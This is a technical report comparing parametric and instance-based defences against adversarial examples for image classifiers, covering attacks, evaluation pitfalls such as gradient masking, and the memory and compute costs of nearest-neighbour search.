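# Parametric and instance-based defences for machine-learning classifiers: what each costs and how well each resists adaptive attackers

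## What the two kinds of defence keep, and how a defence is tested

A machine-learning classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, using a rule learned from labelled examples. Classifiers sort photographs, filter spam and flag malicious files. In 2013 researchers showed that neural networks, the most accurate image classifiers, can misclassify a picture that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. A defence is a change or addition to the classifier that is meant to make adversarial examples harder to produce or easier to detect.

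Suppose a network has been trained on 50,000 labelled pictures to sort small colour photographs into ten classes, such as cat, dog and truck. An engineer can harden it by adversarial training, which means retraining it on altered pictures until its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, give the right answer on those too. The engineer can then delete the 50,000 pictures, because the network needs only its weights. Alternatively, the engineer can leave the weights alone and keep the pictures. For each query, the system then finds the most similar stored pictures and checks whether their labels agree with the network's answer. An altered picture of a cat that the network labels "truck" may still most resemble stored pictures of cats, and the system can detect it by the mismatch.

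### What must be present when a query arrives

The retrained network is a parametric defence, meaning that its behaviour at query time depends on a fixed number of learned values. The network with the picture archive is an instance-based defence, which compares each query with stored examples before it answers. The collection it searches is its store, which may hold raw examples or lists of numbers computed from them. The two kinds differ in whether what they must hold in memory to answer a query grows with the training set. If the engineer collects twice as many photographs, the retrained network still has the same number of weights, while the archive doubles in size. Engineers often build larger networks for larger datasets, but the design does not require it.

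The simplest instance-based classifier is k-nearest neighbours (kNN). It ranks the stored examples by their distance from the query, takes the k closest and outputs the label that most of them carry. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, write the rule as

$$\mathrm{knn}(x)=\mathrm{Maj}\left(y_{\pi_1(x)},\ldots,y_{\pi_k(x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_i(x)$ picks out the i-th nearest stored example, $y$ is that example's label, and Maj returns the commonest label. Here is a store of five points, each with two coordinates, and a query at (2, 2). The last column gives the distances after somebody nudges the query to (2.4, 2.4).

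| Stored point | Position | Label | Distance from (2, 2) | Distance from (2.4, 2.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | cat | 1.41 | 1.98 |
| B | (2, 3) | cat | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| C | (4, 2) | dog | 2.00 | 1.65 |
| D | (4, 3) | dog | 2.24 | 1.71 |
| E | (5, 4) | dog | 3.61 | 3.05 |

With k = 3, the original query's neighbours are B, A and C, and "cat" wins by two votes to one. After the nudge, the neighbours are B, C and D, and "dog" wins. With k = 5, every query would be classified as "dog", since all five points vote each time. A real store works the same way but with far more coordinates. For example, a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072.

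Some designs are harder to classify as parametric or instance-based. A kernel classifier, such as a support vector machine with a curved boundary, discards most training points but keeps those that determine the boundary, and compares each query with them. It is instance-based because the number of points it keeps usually grows with the training set. A cap on that number would make it parametric. A detector that stores only the average of each class also compares queries with reference points, but it is parametric because ten classes give ten averages whether the training set holds fifty thousand pictures or fifty million.

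Some systems use a network only to compute feature vectors, the lists of numbers that one of its layers produces from an input, and then classify those vectors with kNN. Designers combine the two because kNN on raw pixels does badly when inputs have many coordinates. The network has a fixed size, but the system cannot classify an input without its stored examples, so this report counts it as instance-based.

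These definitions do not quite match an older distinction between "lazy" and other learners. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) uses "lazy" for methods that learn no model during training and do all their computation at query time. Of the six techniques it compares, only kNN is lazy. A system that runs kNN after a trained network is lazy only in its last step.

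### Adversarial examples and their size

An attacker who starts from an input $x$ with true label $y$ looks for the small change $\delta$ that does the most damage:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=x+\delta^{*},\qquad \delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,\,y)$$

The loss $L$ grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation limit. The subscript $p$ specifies the norm used to measure the perturbation's size. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The nudge in the table, 0.4 in each direction, has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.4 and an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.57. For images, a common $\ell_\infty$ limit is 8/255, which lets an attacker change every colour value by up to eight steps on a scale from 0 to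 255.

Real attackers need not respect such limits; a malware author cares only that the altered file still runs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that the norm-bounded setting is highly limited, but argue that a classifier that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. Withstanding bounded changes does not establish that a classifier will withstand realistic ones.

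For neural networks, attackers usually approach the maximisation with projected gradient descent (PGD). They compute the direction in which a tiny change to the input raises the loss fastest (the gradient) and take a small step that way. If the step leaves the permitted region, they move the input back to the region's edge. They repeat this process, often hundreds of times. It often finds a damaging change, but it isn't guaranteed to find the worst one.

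That limitation affects both usual scores. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack with a stated limit. Researchers report it beside clean accuracy, the share labelled correctly without any attack. The mean perturbation norm is the average size of the smallest successful change that the attack finds. A weak attack misses adversarial examples or finds ones with larger changes than necessary, so it inflates both robust accuracy and the mean perturbation norm.

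For plain kNN with k = 1, an exact method by Yang and colleagues can find the smallest successful change, so attacks can be checked against it, which is rarely possible. Sitawarin and Wagner compared this method with two of their attacks on handwritten 3s and 5s from MNIST, a standard set of digit images, using 1,000 training pictures of each. The exact method took about 30 hours and found changes with a mean $\ell_2$ norm of 2.48. Their earlier attack took a minute and gave 3.43, so relying on it would overstate the classifier's robustness by nearly 40 per cent. Their improved attack took five minutes and gave 2.75. For larger k, the exact calculation is intractable, so nobody knows how far the best available attack is from finding the smallest successful change.

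### What the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system and its defence, a grey-box attacker knows part, and a black-box attacker knows nothing of the system's internals. Papers use these terms differently. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, use "black-box" for an attacker who knows which defence is in place and how it was trained but doesn't have the trained detector. Many others would call that grey-box. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) further separates attackers who see the classifier's confidence scores from those who see only its final decision.

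An attacker with full knowledge of an instance-based defence also knows its stored examples. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, note that kNN has no weights and uses the training set in their place. Their white-box attacker therefore knows the training set, the value of k, the distance measure and the parameters of any network that computes the features. In *ASK* (2021), the attacker also knows which layers the system uses to search for neighbours.

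The stored training set is a poor choice of secret for a defence. Carlini and colleagues accept secrets in a defence, as cryptographers accept secret keys, if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot extract them by querying the system. Replacing a training set means collecting and labelling new data. Queries may not reveal the stored pictures, but they do reveal how the classifier behaves. Papernot and colleagues began with 100 digit images, queried a kNN classifier for labels and trained a substitute network on them. The substitute agreed with the kNN classifier on 82 to 86 per cent of test images, depending on the training variant.

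### Classifying correctly, or declining to answer

Some defences try to label every altered input correctly. Others may reject an input, meaning they decline to classify it, if it looks unlike the training data. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) defines a defence that can reject as robust on an input if it labels the unaltered input correctly and, for every change within the limit, either gives the correct label or rejects. Rejecting the unaltered input counts as an error, because otherwise a defence that rejected every input would score perfectly.

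Rejection looks like the easier job, and many researchers turned to it for that reason. Tramèr proves that the advantage is small. Suppose a detector is robust at distance $\varepsilon$. Then one can build from it a classifier that never rejects an altered input and is robust at $\varepsilon/2$:

- Take an input that an attacker has moved by at most $\varepsilon/2$. If the detector accepts it, use the detector's label.
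- If the detector rejects it, search within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for any input that the detector accepts. The search must succeed, since the original lies in that range.
- Whatever the search finds lies within $\varepsilon$ of the original, where the detector never accepts a wrong label. So its label there is correct.

The search can take far too long for the construction to yield a practical classifier, but the construction can be used to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. If computing time is ignored, a claim of 90 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255 with rejection implies that a classifier can reach 90 per cent at 4/255 without it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the best classifier known at the time reached about 79 per cent. Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed.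 One could object that the check ignores computing time, which may be what makes detection easier. Tramèr replies that nobody has found a way to increase robustness with extra computation, whereas much evidence suggests that the obstacle is a shortage of data, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did.

### Attacks that fit the defence

An adaptive attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defence. Carlini and Wagner showed how much this matters when they tested a detector, a network with one additional class for adversarial inputs. They first generated adversarial digits against the undefended network, as an attacker unaware of the detector would, and the detector caught 98.5 per cent of them. When they ran the same attack method on the defended network, it succeeded every time, and the average $\ell_2$ change it needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. The first test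 had measured only how well the detector recognises adversarial examples that one method generated against a different network.

By 2020 almost every new defence came with some adaptive test, but these tests were not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. The original evaluators had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. No single strategy worked on all thirteen. A paper's report that its own defence was tested against adaptive attacks is therefore weak evidence, and a serious attempt by outsiders to break the defence is much stronger evidence.

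Tests most often go wrong because of gradient masking, in which the gradient gives the attacker no useful direction even though adversarial examples exist nearby. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which introduces the term, uses a nearest-neighbour classifier as its example. In the five-point store, as the query moves from (2, 2) towards (2.4, 2.4), the vote stays at two to one for "cat" for the first three-quarters of the way. Then D replaces A among the three nearest points and the vote flips. The gradient of the vote is zero except at such jumps, where it is undefined. PGD started at (2, 2) would therefore not move, and a careless evaluator would conclude that the classifier is robust.

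Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call gradients that are missing or wrong for such reasons "shattered". They found that seven of nine defences at one 2018 conference relied on shattered or otherwise unusable gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Shattering can also be unintentional. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces zero gradients in ballot-reading networks to floating-point rounding.

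Attackers can get around kNN's lack of a gradient in several ways. They can replace the hard vote with a smooth one, in which every stored example votes with a weight that decreases with distance from the input, and follow the smooth vote's gradient. They can attack a substitute network and use the resulting adversarial examples against kNN. They can also use the method in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), which needs only the classifier's final decisions.

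In Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 experiments, plain kNN had a clean accuracy of 95.7 per cent on MNIST. Accuracy fell to 78.3 per cent under an attack that moves the input straight towards a cluster of neighbours from another class. A gradient attack on a smoothed version of the vote reduced it to 9.9 per cent, with smaller changes to the input on average. When the same attack was held to an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.2, accuracy was 85.1 per cent. Sitawarin and Wagner suspected that this limit was too small and that $\ell_\infty$ is poorly suited to a classifier based on straight-line distance. The experiment doesn't show whether the 85.1 per cent reflects real resistance or a badly matched attack.

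Athalye and colleagues list signs that a defence may be masking its gradients: black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, or attacks sometimes fail even with no perturbation limit. These checks are still useful. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One resisted attacks that used gradients computed through the defence, but failed against black-box attacks and attacks that used gradients from a substitute model. Another kept its accuracy under both kinds of attack, and the true gradients gave the best attack or close to it, as they should when nothing is masked. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, still lists gradient masking as an open problem, with no single procedure that covers every kind of defence. A kNN defence should at least be tested with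 an attack on a smoothed version of the vote, in which the attacker has access to the store, and with a decision-based attack.

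## What a query costs in time and memory

A defence also has to be affordable to run. For a parametric defence, the cost per query is fixed. The network processes the input once, which engineers call a forward pass, and keeps its parameters in memory. An instance-based defence usually pays for a forward pass too, because it needs the network to compute the query's feature vector. Then it has to search. Exact search compares the query with all $n$ stored vectors of $d$ numbers each, at about one multiplication per stored number. If each number occupies $b$ bytes, the additional costs are

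$$\text{multiplications}=n\,d,\qquad \text{bytes}=n\,d\,b$$

A defence that searches several layers of the network pays both costs for each layer, using that layer's $d$.

ResNet-50, a common image classifier, is the unit of comparison here. A forward pass takes about 4 billion multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition), and its 26 million parameters occupy about 104 MB at 4 bytes each. Suppose a defence stores 256 numbers per picture, also at 4 bytes each. Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) used vectors of this length and databases of up to 50 billion pictures in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*.

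| Store | Memory | Exact search, in ResNet-50 forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million pictures (the ImageNet training set) | 1.3 GB | 0.08 |
| 1 billion pictures | 1 TB | 64 |
| 50 billion pictures | 51 TB | 3,200 |

The last row is hypothetical, since Dubey and colleagues used a more compact representation for their largest store. Their design also needs time or memory that the formula omits, because the design averages the network's predictions for the 50 nearest pictures. Computing those on demand would take 50 more forward passes per query, so they computed the predictions in advance and stored them. Uncompressed, a prediction over ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes 4,000 bytes, about four times as much as the feature vector.

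Memory becomes a problem well before arithmetic does. The store outgrows the network's own weights at about 100,000 vectors, but exact search takes fewer multiplications than a forward pass until the store reaches about 16 million. These thresholds differ because ResNet-50 uses each weight about 150 times per image on average, as its filters slide across it, whereas a search uses each stored number once. A graphics card with 40 GB of memory is full at 39 million vectors, when exact search still needs only as many multiplications as two and a half forward passes. Counting multiplications somewhat understates search time, because the processor must fetch every stored number to do a single multiplication with it and may spend much of its time waiting for memory. Answering queries in batches helps, because the processor can then read the store once for many queries.

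### Why early layers are expensive

The figure of 256 numbers per picture assumes that the vectors have already been compressed. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) searches every layer of a network, and the first layers of its networks output tens of thousands of numbers (activations) per input. Its small MNIST network has about 0.7 million parameters (3 MB), and the first layer outputs 14 × 14 × 64 = 12,544 activations. Storing that layer's activations for 60,000 training pictures takes 3 GB, and storing those of all four layers takes 3.8 GB, more than a thousand times the size of the network.

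The problem is worse for larger pictures. The earliest ResNet-50 layer that Dubey and colleagues tested outputs 256 × 56 × 56 numbers, about 800,000. Storing all of these for the ImageNet training set would take 4.1 TB, and exact search would take more computation than 250 forward passes. They avoided this by averaging the values at neighbouring positions, then keeping the 256 combinations of values that vary most across pictures. Searching early layers therefore requires discarding most of their output.

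Another way to shrink the store is to replace the examples with a few averages. *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (2020) flags unusual pictures by their distance from stored ones. On CIFAR-10, replacing the full store with one to ten cluster centres lowered the detection score from 92.5 out of 100 to between 91.6 and 92.0. However, the task was to spot pictures of unfamiliar classes rather than adversarial examples. *Cluster Paths* (2025) applies the idea to every layer of a network, as a compact alternative to the store that Papernot and McDaniel keep. With a fixed number of centres, such a system counts as parametric.

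### Searching without comparing everything

Approximate search finds most of a query's nearest neighbours without comparing the query with every stored vector. Engineers measure its quality by recall, the share of the true k nearest neighbours that the search returns.

Locality-sensitive hashing, which Papernot and McDaniel used, puts similar vectors into the same bucket. Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space*, describe the simplest version, in which every vector is a string of bits and distance is the number of positions that differ. For 1.28 million strings, it could work as follows:

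- Choose 63 positions at random, and put strings that agree on all 63 into the same bucket. This makes one table. Build 765 such tables, each with its own random positions.
- For each query, look up its bucket in every table and compute exact distances only to the strings found there.
- A stored string that differs from the query in 10 per cent of positions shares its bucket in a given table with probability $0.9^{63}$, about 1 in 760. Over all the tables, the search finds it about 63 per cent of the time. Doubling the number of tables raises this to 86 per cent.
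- A string that differs in 20 per cent of positions shares a bucket with probability $0.8^{63}$, less than one in a million, so each table contributes about one such stray at most.

The hashed search replaces more than a million comparisons with 765 table lookups and perhaps one or two thousand comparisons. But the tables hold 979 million entries. At 4 bytes each, they take 3.9 GB, three times as much as the 256-number vectors. This kind of hashing is therefore a poor fit for a defence that is already short of memory.

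Graph indexes link each stored vector to some of its neighbours. The best known is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small worlds), which *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) describes. Its graph has several layers, with long links in the upper ones and short links at the bottom. A search starts at the top and keeps moving to a linked vector closer to the query. When no link leads closer, it drops to the next layer. In the bottom layer it keeps a queue of the best candidates, and a longer queue raises recall but slows the search.

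Product quantisation saves memory by cutting each vector into short pieces and replacing each piece with the index of the most similar entry in a learned codebook. Using one byte for every four numbers shrinks a vector sixteenfold, which would reduce the billion-picture store from 1 TB to 64 GB. Engineers usually combine this with an inverted file (IVF), which groups the vectors into clusters and scans only those nearest the query. Distances computed from codes are inexact, so many systems fetch the full vectors of the best candidates and rank those again. *Passing the Baton* (2025) explains that DiskANN keeps the codes in memory to guide a graph search and stores the full vectors and the graph's links on disk.

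*NeuRoute* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) compares these methods on one machine with about 1 TB of memory, using 24 threads and image descriptors of 128 numbers each. The paper's own method, also called NeuRoute, is a learned form of hashing with clusters inside each bucket.

| Stored vectors | Index | Recall of 10 nearest | Queries per second | Index size | Build time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | HNSW | 99.8% | 28,084 | 73 GB | 5.9 h |
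| 100 million | IVF, uncompressed | 99.1% | 309 | 52 GB | 7.9 h |
| 100 million | DiskANN | 98.2% | 4,996 | 59 GB | 3.0 h |
| 1 billion | DiskANN | 90.4% | 2,744 | 341 GB | 18.0 h |
| 1 billion | IVF, compressed, with re-ranking | 90.8% | 1,406 | 477 GB | 10.7 h |
| 1 billion | NeuRoute | 90.3% | 2,414 | 127 GB | 0.8 h |

If all 24 threads are busy, these rates imply roughly 1 millisecond per query for HNSW, and 9 milliseconds for DiskANN at a billion vectors. Compression without re-ranking cut the billion-vector index to 40 GB, but recall never exceeded 64 per cent. Wang and colleagues did not test HNSW at a billion vectors because they lacked the memory. *InSituANN* (2026) reports that on another billion-vector dataset, the largest HNSW index that fitted in memory stayed below 70 per cent recall. So memory is still the main limit when a search takes milliseconds.

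Fewer papers measure latency directly. *Toward a Scientific Discovery Engine for Weather and Climate Data* (2026) reports mean query latencies below 100 milliseconds, with recall above 92 per cent, for compressed indexes of 1 to 24 million vectors of 768 numbers. The indexes stayed largely on disk, which suits scientists exploring data better than a classifier handling many queries.

These figures are averages, and a defence depends most on its neighbours when a query is unusual. Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, tuned common indexes to an average recall of 99 per cent. When they retrieved 100 neighbours, 5 to 19 per cent of ordinary queries had recall below 99 per cent. When they tuned indexes on stored vectors and then sent a different kind of query, such as text descriptions used to search for images,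 51 to 99.6 per cent of queries fell below that level.

Adversarial examples also differ from the data in the store, though Loh and Lee did not test any. Losing a few neighbours at random would seldom change a vote among 75. But when Loh and Lee computed the five most common tags among the retrieved items, which is much like taking a label vote, the result differed from that of exact search for up to 27 per cent of queries. A majority label should change less often than a list of five tags, but it may still change for some queries.

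### Attacks on the index

An attacker might try to make the index miss the neighbours that would have exposed an adversarial example. Kapralov and colleagues show how to do this to locality-sensitive hashing by sending queries and watching the answers. Their attacker knows the stored points but not the random positions that the tables use. The attack needs a stored point that lies far from all others, so that a nearby query returns either that point or nothing:

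- Start with a query close to the isolated point, and flip further bits at random until the index stops returning the point.
- The last flip broke every match that remained, so every table that still matched must read that bit. A binary search locates it in a few queries.
- Return to the starting query and flip only that bit. At least one fewer table now matches.
- Repeat until no table matches. The query is still close to the stored point, but the index returns nothing.

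Suppose an engineer adds enough tables to cut the index's failure rate from one query in a thousand to one in a million. An attacker who guesses at random then needs a thousand times as many queries, but this attack needs only about twice as many. Kapralov and colleagues mention a nearest-neighbour classifier as a system that the attack could harm, but they attacked only the index. On most of their datasets, which included MNIST, they could reliably produce failures only at distances well beyond the one that the index's guarantee covers.

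In *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, Andoni, Haris and colleagues (2026) design indexes to withstand a stronger attacker. This attacker has unlimited computing power, picks the stored points, chooses each query after seeing all earlier answers, and knows everything about the index except its random choices. One of their solutions returns a random point from all the acceptable neighbours, so that its answers reveal little about those choices. It needs almost no extra memory, but it slows down when many stored points lie just outside the target distance, which this attacker can arrange.

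Two other solutions avoid the slowdown by keeping many copies of the index and combining their answers with added noise. The number of copies grows with the square root of the number of queries, so a million queries require about a thousand copies, ignoring smaller factors. A fourth solution is correct on every query but needs roughly $d$ times the memory. These results are theorems, and Andoni and colleagues report no experiments. Fewer copies are enough to protect against only the attack by Kapralov and colleagues. *On Differential Privacy for Adaptively Solving Search Problems via Sketching* (2025) shows that the number of copies need grow only with the square root of the number of queries this attack makes, provided that no query has too many stored points near it.

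Loh and Lee offer a practical guarantee that also depends on a secret. Their index applies a random rotation to all vectors, reduces them to one-bit codes and uses the codes to rule out distant vectors, including those in clusters that an ordinary index would skip. For any query chosen without knowledge of the rotation, the chance of missing the recall target stays below a limit that the operator sets. Queries took about two and a half times as long as with a tuned HNSW index but were about 23 times faster than exhaustive search. An attacker who has seen the rotation or the stored codes can make the search fail with certainty. A rotation is a better secret than a training set because the operator can draw a new one and encode the store again. The guarantee does not apply to white-box tests, since a white-box attacker knows the rotation by definition.

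Graph indexes have weaker guarantees on search time. Indyk and Xu (2023), in *Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations*, constructed datasets on which HNSW and a fast-built version of DiskANN need time proportional to the size of the store to reach reasonable accuracy. *On Worst-Case Guarantees for Graph-Based Nearest-Neighbor Search* (2026) describes whether any graph index can guarantee a fast search on every dataset as a major open question. An attacker could exploit these slow searches only by influencing what the store contains.

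An attacker with that power may not need to exploit the approximation. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026), malicious vectors placed at cluster centres harmed exact search about as much as they harmed HNSW and two IVF indexes, when they made up 1 per cent of the store. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) describes an attack that does exploit the links of an HNSW graph, in systems that retrieve documents for language models. The defences it evaluates either discard many harmless documents or leave much of the attack working.

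Exact search is the simplest option for a defence of moderate size. At the scale of ImageNet, it takes under a tenth of the computation of a forward pass and leaves no approximation to attack. At around a billion vectors, exact search takes as much computation as dozens of forward passes, so the risk of an attack on approximate search becomes hard to avoid. Even then, an attacker who can compute gradients through the feature network may find it easier to move the query towards the wrong neighbours than to make the search miss the right ones.

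### Parametric defences that need many passes

Some parametric defences need much more computation per query than others. Adversarial training adds computation during training, but the trained network answers each query in one forward pass. Randomised smoothing also stores no examples, but it classifies many noisy copies of each input and outputs the most common label. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change to the input below a certain $\ell_2$ size would alter the result. Researchers call this guarantee a certificate.

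*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) runs a ResNet-50 on 10,100 noisy copies of each ImageNet picture. The same amount of computation would be enough for an exact search over 158 billion vectors, three times the size of the largest store in the first table. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that standard certification takes 9.8 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and over 120 seconds for an ImageNet picture, while its own faster method takes 0.7 and 10.8 seconds.

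An operator who wants only the label, without a certificate, can use fewer altered copies of the input. *AdaptDel* (2025), which smooths text classifiers by deleting random parts of the input, uses 1,000 samples to predict and 4,000 to certify. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) reduces certification to a single pass but still needs 50 passes for the label, which take as much arithmetic as an exact search over 780 million vectors. Its certificates are also weaker because they limit the error rate across inputs rather than proving anything about each one. *RRISE* (Park, 2026) trains a second network to predict the outcome of up to 10,000 noisy passes in a single pass. Its certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of the slower method's. Preparing the training data takes so much computation that *RRISE* yields a net saving only after about 100,000 queries.

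Purification is slow for a different reason. The defence adds noise to the input and then runs a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise in many small steps, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise. Each step needs at least one pass through a large network. *DRIFT* (2025) measured DiffPure, a well-known purifier, at 5.5 to 17 seconds per ImageNet picture, depending on how much noise it adds, with about 7 GB of graphics memory. DRIFT is a competing defence, so its comparison may be biased against DiffPure, but *NADD* (2026), a purification paper, reports similar timings of 1.2 seconds per ImageNet picture with 10 steps and 24.7 seconds with 200. DiffPure's 7 GB is about five times what the ImageNet store needs. A nearest-neighbour defence over that store uses fewer resources than either smoothing or purification.

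### Updating the store, and giving it away

Adding an example to an instance-based defence takes one forward pass and, in the running example, 1 KB of memory. Retraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet takes the equivalent of about 350 million forward passes (90 epochs, with three forward passes' worth of work per image in each), and adversarial training multiplies that. Engineers can instead fine-tune a trained network on a few new examples, but they then have to check that it still works on everything else, whereas an example added to a store affects only the queries near it.

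The advantage shrinks when the store sits behind an approximate index. Loh and Lee tuned several indexes to 99 per cent average recall, then replaced a tenth of the vectors five times. The share of queries with recall below 99 per cent rose from 13.5 to 22.3 per cent for an uncompressed IVF index and from 11.1 to 16.7 per cent for an HNSW index. Restoring recall requires either retuning the index on queries whose true neighbours are known or rebuilding it. Rebuilding takes hours at a billion vectors with most of the methods above. Graph indexes also need their links repaired after deletions. In Loh and Lee's proposed index, deleting a vector marks one bit, and inserting a vector requires encoding it and rearranging part of one cluster.

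Changing the feature network takes more compute, because vectors from the old and new networks are not comparable and the operator has to run every stored picture through the new network. For the ImageNet training set, that means 1.28 million passes, which add little to the compute used for training. For a billion pictures, the passes take about three times as much compute as training the network.

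The store also poses a privacy risk when the system runs outside its operator's control, for example on customers' phones. A store of raw examples exposes the training data directly. Feature vectors hide the pictures from casual inspection, but anyone with both the network and the store can compute a photograph's vector and check whether the store contains it. Trained networks can leak such information too, but an attacker has to infer it from their behaviour. *Cluster Paths* recommends its compact summaries where privacy rules out keeping the training set, and considers the full store suitable for servers and research. Keeping the store on a server protects the examples, but users must then send every query to the server.

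If someone withdraws permission to use a photograph, the operator of an instance-based system can delete the photograph's vector from the store at once, whereas a trained network has no single parameter to delete. But in most instance-based systems the feature network learned from the same photographs, so deleting the vector doesn't remove the photograph's influence on that network.

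## Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training is the parametric defence that other defences usually have to beat. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form by writing it as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\right]$$

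The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change to a picture that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is over the weights $\theta$, to keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. If the loss were low for every permitted change to a picture, no attack within the limit could succeed on it. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate the solution with PGD.

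### One training step

For each batch of training pictures, the procedure is as follows:

- Move each picture to a random point within the permitted distance $\varepsilon$.
- Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, and move every colour value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
- Project the result back into the permitted region: if a colour value has moved by more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, set it to the nearest permitted value.
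- Repeat the last two operations until there have been $K$ attack steps.
- Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered pictures and their correct labels, and update the weights to lower the loss.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. A colour value of 100 can therefore end anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 103 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection returns it to 108.

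By Danskin's theorem, updating the weights at a single adversarial example reduces the worst-case loss if that example is the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for a typical network, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses, which led them to conjecture that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

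### The cost of training

Ordinary training computes one gradient per batch. Adversarial training with $K$ attack steps computes $K$ more, so it does roughly $K+1$ times the gradient work. The measurements in Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, fit this rule. Compared with one attack step, two steps raised the computation by half and three doubled it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that training with ten attack steps takes nine times as much computation as ordinary training. This is a little below the eleven the rule predicts, probably because an attack step can skip the gradient for the weights. After training, a query still takes one forward pass.

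Training against an attack that takes a single large step requires less computation, but the network may then learn to resist only that step. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained this way with a perturbation limit of 12/255 classified 80 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, but none under strong attack. A modified single-step method avoided this collapse and kept accuracy under attack at 32 per cent.

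Wang and colleagues reduced the computation needed for adversarial training without lowering robust accuracy. They did most of the training on downsized images with one attack step, then fine-tuned briefly on full-size images with three. Robust accuracy was 52.5 per cent, the same as with three steps throughout, but it fell to 50.6 per cent with one step throughout.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

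PGD has settings that an evaluator can choose badly, so scores from different papers were hard to compare. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks with nothing to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. Square Attack changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, so it needs no gradient. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks.

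The combination works better than any one attack because some classifiers defeat a particular attack and attacks with similar overall scores often succeed on different pictures. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences that involve no randomness. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight. Long PGD runs can still overestimate robust accuracy. The single-step method described above scored 51.3 per cent at 8/255 under 50 steps of PGD, but 42.4 per cent under AutoAttack.

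RobustBench is a public leaderboard of AutoAttack results. Its rules exclude defences that have no useful gradient (such as a hard kNN vote), make random choices (such as randomised smoothing and diffusion purification) or run an optimisation for each query, because AutoAttack could overestimate their robustness. We therefore cannot infer how robust instance-based defences are from their absence from the leaderboard.

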